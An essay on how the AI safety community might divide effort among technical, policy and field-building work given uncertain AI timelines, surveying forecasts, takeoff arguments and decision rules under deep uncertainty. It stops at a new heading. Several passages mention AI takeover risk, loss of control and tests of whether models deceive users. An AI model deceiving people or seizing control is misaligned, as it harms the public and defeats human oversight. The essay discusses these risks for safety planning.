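# Choosing between technical, policy and field-building work on AI safety when timelines are deeply uncertain

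## The three kinds of work and what is uncertain

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms range from AI systems acting against their makers' intentions to small groups of people using AI to take power. The people working on AI safety, and the funders who pay many of them, divide their effort among technical research, policy work and building up the field itself. Some of this work takes years to have any effect, and some helps only if the most consequential AI systems arrive soon, so the right division depends on when they arrive, which nobody knows.

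The question is almost a decade old in this form. In January 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a talk titled *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*. He asked what portfolio of work the field should want, meaning how a community should divide its people or money among the kinds of work, and how uncertainty affects the answer. He said he was offering a framing and not answers.

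### Technical work, policy work and field-building

Technical work is research and engineering to make AI systems safe. It ranges from theory, where people prove theorems about properties a safe learning algorithm should have, to experiments on existing models, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. At the experimental end, an engineer at an AI company might design a test of whether a model will deceive its users, code and run it, and study the failures. A colleague might work on interpretability, which means explaining in human terms why a model does what it does.

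Policy work tries to change what governments and AI companies require or do, through research, advice, advocacy or public service. One example is working for a committee of the US Congress. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* explains that committee staff specialise and write more of the bills than staff in a member's personal office, who handle whatever comes in. Even fairly junior people can have influence there, because politicians rely on the few experts they trust. Becoming one of those experts tends to take a long time.

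Field-building means recruiting, training, funding and organising people who will later do technical or policy work. One example is running MATS, a Berkeley programme that gives newcomers a period of research under an experienced mentor. The usual argument for field-building is that it can lead to more work than you could do yourself. Asya Bergal makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), she argues roughly that if you can spend a little time on research yourself, or the same time getting an equally talented friend to spend a whole career on it, the friend's career is probably worth more. She acknowledges that this depends on assumptions about how good your own research would have been and how easily you can persuade people as able as you are.

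These jobs overlap. When the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, officials set a performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed to fall just below the threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* describes this case, which shows that someone involved in drafting the rule has to understand chips. A technical adviser to a legislature provides that kind of expertise. An evaluator at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, may do much the same daily work as the company engineer, but for readers in government.

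The boundary of field-building is also unclear. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy said it would probably not fund an academic lab's general research under that programme, but might fund a training course at the same lab. Funders also differ in the priority they give field-building. One of Coefficient Giving's three major teams on AI risk works on field-building. When EA Funds launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it made technical safety and governance the primary focus and listed field-building and forecasting among the areas that support them.

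Jobs that are hard to classify can be sorted by what they are meant to change first: a model, a rule, or the supply of people. An evaluator does technical work if the findings go back to the developer for repairs, and policy work if they go to a regulator. Many jobs will still fall between categories, and any headcount of the three kinds depends partly on how the counter classified them.

### One person's job and a community's portfolio

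A person usually does best to specialise in one kind of work, because most of the skills take years to acquire. The community can still spread its effort by having different people specialise in different kinds. For example, if the best division of the community's effort were 50% technical, 30% policy and 20% field-building (invented figures), it would be a poor plan for any one researcher to split the week in those proportions between interpretability, congressional briefings and recruiting students.

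Cotton-Barratt (2017) made this point in a second talk, *What does (and doesn't) AI mean for effective altruism?* He used the example of Harry, Hermione and Ron, who have three tasks to do and must take one each. Hermione is the best at all three, but she can't do them all, so they need the assignment that gets everything done tolerably well. He proposed that people first discuss the ideal portfolio together. Each person then asks where the community departs from it, and which of those gaps they are comparatively well placed to fill. The same logic applies to research bets. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued for having different teams work under different assumptions about future systems. Some of the work will turn out useless, but at least one team is more likely to have assumed the right thing.

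This is why advice about the portfolio can sound wrong as advice to a person. Bergal thinks that many of the people whom technical and policy organisations are now hiring would have more impact founding a field-building organisation or joining one early. She presents this as a claim about the overall allocation of talent, meaning that the community has too few field-builders at the margin. She calls it an intuition and has no rigorous method behind it. Even if she is right, a gifted theorist with no interest in organising events should probably keep doing technical work.

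People with the same beliefs about AI may also be right to act differently because they are at different stages of their careers. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd compared a new graduate with someone who has spent ten years rising through government, and guessed that the official might be ten or a hundred times better placed to help. A student therefore has reason to focus on scenarios in which AI takes somewhat longer, because they will have had time to become useful, while the official can concentrate on the next two or three years.

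### Timelines, takeoff and the critical period

A timeline is the time until a stated AI milestone. People often leave the milestone out, and then it is hard to tell whether they disagree. Three milestones come up constantly:

- **Full automation of AI research.** AI systems can do the research and development that produces better AI systems, without human researchers.
- **AI better than experts at nearly everything.** The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, gives dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
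- **Transformative AI.** This milestone concerns the effects of AI on the world and not its score on any set of tasks.

Even "transformative AI" has more than one definition. Open Philanthropy used the term for AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's definition could be met before Open Philanthropy's. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is vaguer still. Ord notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already qualified. He would set the bar somewhat higher, but that need not mean he has a different view of what those systems can do.

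Takeoff separates the first milestone from the other two. The term refers to how fast AI capability rises once AI does most AI research. In Todd's account, once an AI agent can do a researcher's job, a company can run enough copies of it on the chips it already owns to equal perhaps ten million researchers, which would enlarge the AI research workforce about a thousandfold. The copies find better algorithms, which make better researchers, and the loop repeats. The stock of chips limits how many experiments they can run, so progress would not speed up a thousandfold. Todd cites an estimate from Forethought, a research group, that five years' worth of progress in one year is quite plausible.

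Two people can agree that AI research will be fully automated in 2029 and still differ by a decade on when transformative AI will arrive, because one expects a fast takeoff and the other expects shortages of chips and data to slow progress. A plan that needs two years' warning after AI research is automated might work if shortages slow progress but fail if takeoff is fast.

The critical period is the years in which people make the decisions that most affect the outcome, and it need not coincide with any milestone. If governments and companies settle the rules for automated AI research before the automation happens, the critical period comes early. Cotton-Barratt raised the opposite possibility, that much of the influence over the future lies in what people want from AI after it exists. In that case the critical period comes later, and it may make sense to work on people's wants then. Ord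 picks transformative AI as his planning threshold because plans that mature after it are likely to be seriously disrupted. This is a sensible default, though it treats what could be a period of several years as a single date.

### Work that arrives too late

Payoff delay is the time between starting a piece of work and its first effect on what AI developers or governments do. A student might begin a two-year degree in January 2027 and then need a year in a job before anyone acts on her advice. Her payoff delay is three years, so her first effect comes at the start of 2030. A research institute founded at the same time that needs five years to influence developers or governments has its first effect in 2032. If the critical period is 2028 and 2029, both effects come too late and are worth little, however good the degree or the institute. If the critical period begins in 2035, both come in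 time, and the institute has had three years to grow since its first effect.

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from plan to real influence, and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. If a late book is worth nothing, the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, which is more than many people in a hurry would guess. The result depends on his estimate of the chance, and someone who puts it at three in five would keep only 40%. Ord also argues that safety work is scarcer now than it will be later, which favours direct work today and sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. Allowing for both considerations, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect would still find it the best about half the time.

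This worry applies most obviously to field-building, because recruits have to learn the work before doing it. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a commenter who expects AI to surpass top experts in 2028 would already put less into the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that newcomers no longer need five years of research experience to contribute, because AI models fill in the gaps. If the reply is correct, the delay before recruits contribute is shrinking as AI improves, and estimates based on past delays would be too long.

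How long work takes to have an effect depends on the particular project, and technical, policy and field-building work each include both fast and slow projects. 80,000 Hours reports that some people move into technical safety work from other quantitative fields in under a year, while others need several years of preparation. In policy, state legislatures act much more quickly than the federal government.

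### Odds that nobody agrees on

Cotton-Barratt's January 2017 slides contain a simple rule for comparing work aimed at different scenarios:

ratio of value = odds ratio × leverage ratio

In the August talk, he explained leverage as roughly how much a year of your best work would change the outcome if the scenario in question is the true one. Suppose early AI is half as likely as late AI, but a year's work would do three times as much good in the early case. Work on the early case then has 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the expected value, so the next year of work should go there. But as more people work on early-scenario projects, they use up the best opportunities and leverage falls. Once the leverage ratio has dropped to 2, work on either scenario is equally valuable. These diminishing returns are one reason he gave for thinking in portfolios instead of putting all the work into one option.

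He sketched what each timeline would call for. If AI was less than ten years away, there would be no time for a degree followed by a doctorate, and the people who could help would mostly be those already in position. Ten to twenty-five years would allow careers, networks and academic fields to grow. For twenty-five to sixty years he favoured sound foundations, and for longer timelines, broad institutions that could equip later generations. Someone who heard him in 2017, started a computing degree that autumn and went straight on to a doctorate would be finishing about now, as the ten years of his shortest timeline run out.

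Timelines were only one item on the January list. He also asked how many major groups would be building advanced AI, whether they would be in companies, governments or universities, whether they would race one another, and how openly they would work. He thought people should try to change only things that they can shift, that affect the outcome, and for which they know which direction is better. He judged the amount of well-directed safety work a good target and timelines a bad one. But timelines still matter even if nobody tries to change them, because different timelines clearly call for different work.

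The weak point of the rule is the odds. In ordinary risk, the odds are known. Everyone accepts that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six, so anyone can work out whether a bet on it is worth taking. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to results. The DMDU Society, a professional association for decision making under deep uncertainty, adds disagreement over which consequences matter and how much.

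AI safety has all of these disputes. Expert forecasts for similar milestones lie decades apart. No accepted model estimates how much one more committee staffer reduces the risk compared with one more interpretability researcher. People who fear loss of control over AI will weigh results differently from people who mainly fear a seizure of power. In the example above, changing the odds of early AI from 1:2 to 1:5 lowers 1.5 to 0.6 and reverses the advice, and nobody has the evidence to rule out either set of odds.

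Ord argues that everyone should hold a broad probability distribution over dates because informed people differ so much. This helps with overconfidence but does not by itself remove deep uncertainty. Two people can both hold broad distributions and still disagree about the odds, and neither can infer from a distribution over dates what a given hire achieves.

In these conditions, RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* recommends looking for policies that work reasonably well across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the policy that is optimal for a single best estimate. A community sure that AI will arrive within two years might close every training course and move everyone to urgent testing and lobbying. That may be its best choice if the forecast is right, but if AI takes fifteen years, the community will have few successors and not much of a field. A mixed portfolio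 would do somewhat worse if AI arrives in two years and far better if it takes fifteen. Formal decision rules differ on how much to give up in the first case to do better in the second.

Cotton-Barratt wanted most projects to have one main scenario in mind, with the collection of projects covering the range of timelines. He thought it a bad strategy to do only things that seem generically good on all timelines, because many of the best opportunities become visible only when someone pictures a definite scenario. But he did ask that each project not undermine the others. His example was a campaign announcing that AI will definitely arrive in five years. If AI takes twenty-five, then by year fifteen a lot of people will say they have heard that before and stop paying attention.

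## Forecasts of when and how fast, and how they have scored

Applying Cotton-Barratt's rule requires odds for early and late AI, which people usually get from forecasts. Forecasters use four main methods: surveying experts, pooling predictions on a public platform, extrapolating trends in the computing power used to train AI, and asking one well-informed person for a full probability distribution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND. Language models wrote most of the text, and the human researchers report correcting wrong citations and outdated facts in the drafts, so the figures are worth checking against their sources.

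### Surveys, platforms and models

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is one of the earlier surveys. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075.

Sarma and colleagues give 2047 as the median forecast in the most recent large survey for when machines will outperform people at every task. They cite a journal article from October 2025, but the 2,778 researchers answered the survey in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). That was less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first released the results in January 2024 as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

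The 2047 median for machines doing every task better and more cheaply was 13 years earlier than the median from the previous survey, taken only 14 months before. The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later. Firms take time to adopt a technology, but seven decades seems too long for that to explain the whole gap, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the two questions always get very different answers. A planner who relied on the 2047 date would choose a very different portfolio from one who relied on 2116.

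Survey forecasts also depend on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then fits a curve through each person's three points and merges the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose someone answers 10% by 2033, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100 (invented figures). Many curves pass through those points, and they give different probabilities for 2028, the figure a planner needs to choose between a two-year project and a six-month one.

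Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a newer survey, from December 2024, of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the order of a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize) was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the September result holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

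On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the average predicted time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year window. Models based on computing power work differently. The modeller estimates how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, then projects when chip prices and spending will make that affordable. According to Sarma and colleagues, platforms and models of this kind now put their central estimates in the 2030s. The spread is still huge. In his Forethought essay, Ord points to a 2023 collection of leading estimates for transformative AI in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. (An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the date falls before it and a 10% chance that it falls after.)

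Sarma and colleagues give the shift towards earlier dates more weight because it appears across independent methods. I would discount this a little because the methods share some evidence. People who forecast on Metaculus can read the surveys and the models, and everyone has watched the same chatbots improve.

 

Experts on forecasting panels also disagree about the near term. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from LEAP, its standing expert panel, in November 2025. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant, was 28%. A commenter who checked the underlying report argued that the summary misreports this question, so the percentages warrant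 some caution.

Forecasts also differ with how closely people work with the technology. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The staff see more of the technology, but people who expect AI to matter soon are also more likely to take a job there.

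### What individual forecasters expect

A full distribution holds more information than a median. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reproduces it, peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance that the milestone arrives by then. It puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Someone who heard only the median, 2030, would probably imagine a range of a year or two either side.

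| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Central forecast | Spread or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI, in his sense | Median 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Perhaps 2028 or 2029 |
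| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | If nothing slows development |

The November figures for Kokotajlo and for Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by the podcaster Patel (2026) on 27 November. Kokotajlo now gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway version of the research loop, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Earlier in the year he gave a 28% chance of a very similar milestone by almost the same deadline. Patel summarises Erdil's figure as around 20% before 2029, but Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years, which is a lower chance over a longer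 period. Erdil has also changed his forecast, though by less. His earlier median for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind over the three months to mid-November, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Progress in mathematics moved him most. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

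Patel's argument depends on what AI research is like. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts that progress has favoured well-defined problems, but thinks this matters less for AI research, because mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mostly want a recipe that trains a better model and can test whether it does. He seems right about the companies' aims, but his argument is weaker on testing, since a full-scale training run occupies scarce chips for weeks, whereas a computer can check a proof with little computation.

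Paul Christiano, an Anthropic researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, is more alarmed. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November he told an audience in Toronto of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

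Only the last of those figures is a timeline. An estimate of takeover risk combines the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives with the chance that people then fail to control it. Someone could share Christiano's dates but put the takeover risk much lower because they expect safety methods to work.

### Eighteen months of scores

In October 2026 Todd checked a year and a half of forecasts against events and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

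The table gives Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks, which he made after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, and other people's forecasts for the remaining measures.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
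| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was one of the most aggressive forecasts and also one of the most accurate. In its scenario, AI automates AI research and then improves very quickly. According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely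 year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Of his five formal forecasts, three had outcomes within his stated range and two were much too slow.

Some forecasters did predict the pace of AI progress in 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a different group's median forecasts with results for the end of 2025. The group predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were about right on a test of AI research engineering and too low on a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%). Their one large error was on a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low. The large errors in other forecasts therefore came partly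 from who was answering and when.

These scores are good evidence against forecasts that relied on AI progress slowing to its pre-2024 pace. Todd says this was a large part of his own mistake, because he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The scores also give some reason to listen more to people who expected fast progress.

Todd's benchmarks, revenue figures and task lengths all come from the same fast period, so they are much weaker evidence about the date of transformative AI than separate tests would be. Consider someone who gives a short timeline a one in three chance and thinks a benchmark surprise is twice as likely if the timeline is short. One surprise moves their odds from 1:2 to 1:1, a 50% chance. Five surprises counted as independent would move the odds to 16:1, or about 94%. If all five had the same cause, the right answer is much closer to 50%.

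A forecaster can also predict benchmark scores correctly but misjudge what they imply about when transformative AI will arrive. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath more than three years earlier than Todd forecast, but transformative AI comes three years sooner only if the remaining obstacles shrink at the same rate. In mathematics they did shrink. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights, and had given only a 7% chance of AI solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. The absence of large economic effects suggests that other obstacles have not shrunk as fast. Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, along with benchmarks that often become too easy within two years of release.

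### How fast AI improves once it does the research

There is even less evidence about takeoff, because AI research has not yet been fully automated. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict exactly how much this would speed up progress.

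Erdil thinks his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is about whether AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips, and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, could keep finding more efficient methods until they had made perhaps ten years' progress in six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that they could. Kokotajlo thinks a large acceleration is more likely than not, and expects current weaknesses, such as the amount of data AI needs to learn, to disappear fairly quickly once it begins.

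Patel offers a historical reason for expecting a fast takeoff. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before it was published in 2017. If useful ideas often go undiscovered for years, a huge number of AIs doing persistent research might find them quickly without many more chips. But this is one case, picked with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many overlooked ideas there are. A takeoff that used them up in a few months would be much smaller than the one Kokotajlo expects. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the assumptions of takeoff models as hard as people challenge those of climate and macroeconomic models.

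Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together if the milestone is transformative AI, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, with transformative AI another five years away at the current pace. Transformative AI then arrives at the end of 2028 if takeoff produces five years' progress in one year, and at the end of 2032 if there is no acceleration. Someone who forecasts 2028 is therefore more or less assuming a fast takeoff. Ord also connects the two, saying that if transformative AI arrived within two years, he would bet that a company had recklessly started a loop of self-improvement.

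This arithmetic doesn't apply to the date at which AI research is automated. If automation comes early, the remaining research problems may be easier than people thought, which would suggest a fast takeoff. But companies would also own fewer chips for experiments, which would suggest a slower one. None of these forecasts shows which effect is larger. A test of portfolios should therefore include a future in which automation comes early and takeoff is slow, because it would leave several years for work that a fast takeoff would make useless.

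### Whether the uncertainty is deep

Ord argues for broad distributions because experts continue to disagree. He reasons that holding a narrow one requires you to think your equally informed peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do, when they presumably do about half the time. He adds that the experts' own distributions are broad and overlap a good deal. He suggests that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra would be a reasonable choice.

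You can still use a broad probability distribution over dates to choose between projects, by multiplying each year's probability by a project's value in that year and choosing the project with the highest total. Ord does this himself when he works out how much value a book loses if it might come too late. Uncertainty about dates would be wide but not deep if everyone accepted his mixture.

The weights are hard to choose. Suppose Kokotajlo's chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is about 50% and Erdil's is about 20%, and that a year's work has twice the leverage if the explosion happens that early. Equal weights give a 35% chance. Under Cotton-Barratt's rule, the ratio of value is then (35/65) × 2, or about 1.08, which slightly favours work on the early case. Someone who trusts Erdil three times as much gets 27.5% and a ratio of about 0.76, which favours the late case. Track records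 might help to set the weights, but the scores so far cover one short period and none of the milestones in question. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

Different probabilities can still lead to the same choice. If leverage were five times as high in the early case as in the late one, even Erdil's 20% would give a ratio of 1.25 in favour of the early case, and both men should work on it. Patel reports that they agreed their probabilities did not differ hugely, and that society needs a sensible plan on either view.

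Past revisions are another reason not to rely too heavily on any one forecast distribution. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expected to say 50% next year, they should say 50% now. Yet the surveys and Metaculus have both moved to much earlier dates. Individuals have been less consistent. Kokotajlo's dates, for example, moved later between 2023 and early 2026, and then sharply earlier. Revisions this large within a year suggest that the published distributions, including their widths, are provisional.

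Whether the uncertainty about dates is deep therefore depends on the decision. A planner can use the forecasts as ordinary odds when the same portfolio is best under every set of weights that informed people defend. But if a modest change in the weights reverses the choice, as it does with a leverage ratio of two, the planner needs another way to decide.

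## Ways to choose without agreed probabilities

The calculations so far use expected value, which needs a probability for every future. Other decision rules need fewer probabilities or none, and decision theorists proposed most of them in the 1950s. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND have developed since the 1990s, uses these rules within a longer process for testing and improving plans.

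### Decision rules on a small example

Suppose a town has to choose a water plan before it knows whether its climate will turn wet, stay mixed or turn dry. The table gives invented figures for each plan's net benefit, in millions a year.

| Plan | Wet | Mixed | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Recycle wastewater | 85 | 70 | 8 |
| Desalinate seawater | 50 | 50 | 20 |

In the formulas below, u(s, f) is the value of strategy s in future f, and p(f) is the probability of that future.

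To find a plan's expected value, the town multiplies its value in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the results:

choose the s with the largest Σ p(f) × u(s, f)

If the probabilities are 50% wet, 30% mixed and 20% dry, building nothing scores 68, recycling about 65 and desalination 44. If all three futures are equally likely, recycling wins by 54.3 to 53.3. Some people assign equal probabilities whenever they have no reason to prefer others, which is called Laplace's principle of insufficient reason.

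Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, compares plans only by their worst results:

choose the s with the largest min over f of u(s, f)

The worst results are 0, 8 and 20, so the town should desalinate. Choosing this way requires no probabilities, but the town gives up half of the available benefit if the climate turns wet.

Leonard Savage's rule, minimax regret, looks at how far a plan falls short of the best plan on the list in the same future:

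regret(s, f) = best(f) − u(s, f)

choose the s with the smallest max over f of regret(s, f)

The best results in the three futures are 100, 70 and 20. Building nothing falls short of the best result by up to 20, if the climate turns dry. Recycling falls short by up to 15 and desalination by up to 50, both if it turns wet. Recycling has the smallest maximum shortfall, so the town should choose it.

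Regret also has a proportional form, in which the planner divides each shortfall by the best available result:

proportional regret(s, f) = (best(f) − u(s, f)) ÷ best(f)

Recycling now looks worse, because in the dry future it delivers 8 of a possible 20, a shortfall of 60%. Desalination never falls short by more than 50%, so it comes out best. Absolute regret counts a lost million the same in every future, while proportional regret counts losing half of what was achievable the same whether 20 million or 100 million was at stake. Absolute regret makes more sense if the benefits are in the same units and the town cares about the total. Proportional regret is common in cost comparisons. For example, one chart in Lempert (2017), *Scenarios Emergent!*, slides by a RAND researcher who helped create robust decision making, plots each strategy's cost as a percentage above the cheapest.

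The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and worst cases. The planner picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express optimism:

choose the s with the largest α × (max over f of u(s, f)) + (1 − α) × (min over f of u(s, f))

With α below about 0.26, the town should desalinate. Between 0.26 and 0.35 it should recycle, and above 0.35 it should build nothing. The mixed future doesn't affect the answer, because no plan has its unique best or worst result there.

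Satisficing means looking for a plan that is good enough as often as possible. The planner sets a threshold t and counts the futures in which each plan reaches it:

choose the s with the largest (number of futures in which u(s, f) ≥ t) ÷ (total number of futures)

This is also called the domain criterion. With a threshold of 15, desalination passes in all three futures. With a threshold of 65, recycling does best, passing in two. With a threshold of 90, building nothing is the only option that passes in any future. A planner can also set the threshold on regret. If a regret of 15 or less is acceptable, recycling passes in every future.

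The same nine numbers can justify any of the three plans, depending on the rule, so the town has to decide what it is worried about. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) suggests matching the rule to the decision. A threshold rule suits a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water. A regret rule suits someone who also worries about paying for a plant that proves unnecessary. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight the bad futures should get.

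### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

Lempert describes robust decision making (RDM) as a conventional analysis run backwards. In a conventional analysis, people first agree on what the future will probably be like, then work out the best plan, and then check how sensitive it is to their assumptions. In RDM, analysts start with a proposed plan, look for the conditions under which it fails, and use what they find to improve it. This may allow people to agree on a plan even if they never agree on a forecast.

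One of the largest applications concerns the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that helps manage the river, and seven states began a study of whether the river could meet their needs over the next 50 years.

RDM begins with framing the decision. Analysts and the people affected fill in a table called XLRM, after the letters for its four parts.

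| Part | What it contains | The Colorado study |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the planners' control | River flows inferred from historical records, paleoclimate records and climate models; six scenarios for demand; two for how the system operates |
| L | Policy levers | Saving water in cities and on farms, reusing wastewater, desalination |
| R | Relationships between actions and results | A monthly simulation of the river, its users and 12 reservoirs from 2012 to 2060 |
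| M | Measures of performance | An average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flowing to the lower basin over any ten years; Lake Mead's surface above 1,000 feet; cost |

(An acre-foot is the amount of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.)

The analysts then ran the existing management plan through 23,508 futures, covering every combination of flow, demand and operation. The plan missed its goals in many of them, and the analysts looked for what those failures had in common. The lower basin was vulnerable when the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow also averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. The historical record already contained such conditions, so they could not easily be dismissed as a product of climate models. The upper basin was vulnerable mainly to a decline in supply that appeared only in projections.

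The remaining steps are to examine the trade-offs and revise the strategies, and in practice analysts go back and forth between them. The Colorado study put together four portfolios of new measures. One focused on reliability and another on the environment. A third combined all the measures from those two, and a fourth included only the measures they shared. The simulated managers added measures as conditions worsened instead of building everything at once.

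In the futures with declining supply, the reliability and all-inclusive portfolios left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, at a cost of $5.5–7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio protected the lake less well but cost $4.75–5.25 billion. The common portfolio contained the measures that most parties could accept. This kept costs down but limited how much the basin could do about a shortage.

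The basin's managers then developed the measures with the least regret. Evan Bloom at RAND later compared the gradual approach with two fixed plans. Keeping the current management had high regret if the river ran low, and implementing everything had high regret if it ran high. The gradual plans were more balanced, but no portfolio was sufficient in every plausible future. Bloom's results suggest that someone who gives a severe decline in supply about a 30% chance should already be considering more drastic measures, such as water markets and new pricing.

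This is good evidence that RDM can change what a large group of quarrelling parties plans to do. It is much harder to establish whether it led to a better outcome than ordinary planning would have, because no one can observe what would have happened on the Colorado River without it.

RDM also takes a lot of work, and many organisations cannot afford to build the simulation it needs. Lempert recommends it when uncertainty is deep, the system is complicated and there are many ways to hedge. If the system is simple enough to reason about directly, ordinary scenario planning may be sufficient. Some questions, including how to divide AI safety work, have no accepted model to simulate. For these, Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, recommend using a set of plausible models. They treat each run as a "what if" experiment that works out the consequences of one set of assumptions, not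 as a prediction.

### Finding the conditions for failure

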